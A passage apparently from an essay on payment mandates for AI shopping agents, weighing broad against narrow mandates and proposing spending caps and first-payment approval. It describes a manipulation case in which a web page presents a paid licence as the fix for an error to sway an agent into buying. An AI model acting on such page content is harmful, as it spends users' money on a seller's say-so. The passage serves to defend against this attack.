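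The signature on a mandate is valid whether or not the seller is honest. If the user signs a broad mandate, the agent has to judge whether a purchase fits it, and a page that presents a licence as the fix for an error is written to influence that judgement. A narrow mandate avoids this problem by naming the seller, but the agent cannot use it to buy from a service it has not yet found.

For services the agent discovers, a developer could combine a low monthly spending limit with a requirement that the user approve the first payment to each new seller, however small. The agent would then have to ask before paying the licence fee, and the prompt would show the seller's name, the price and that the request for payment came only from a web page. Some users would still pay, as many of Yan's participants did for the $12 insurance, but the monthly limit would cap their losses.
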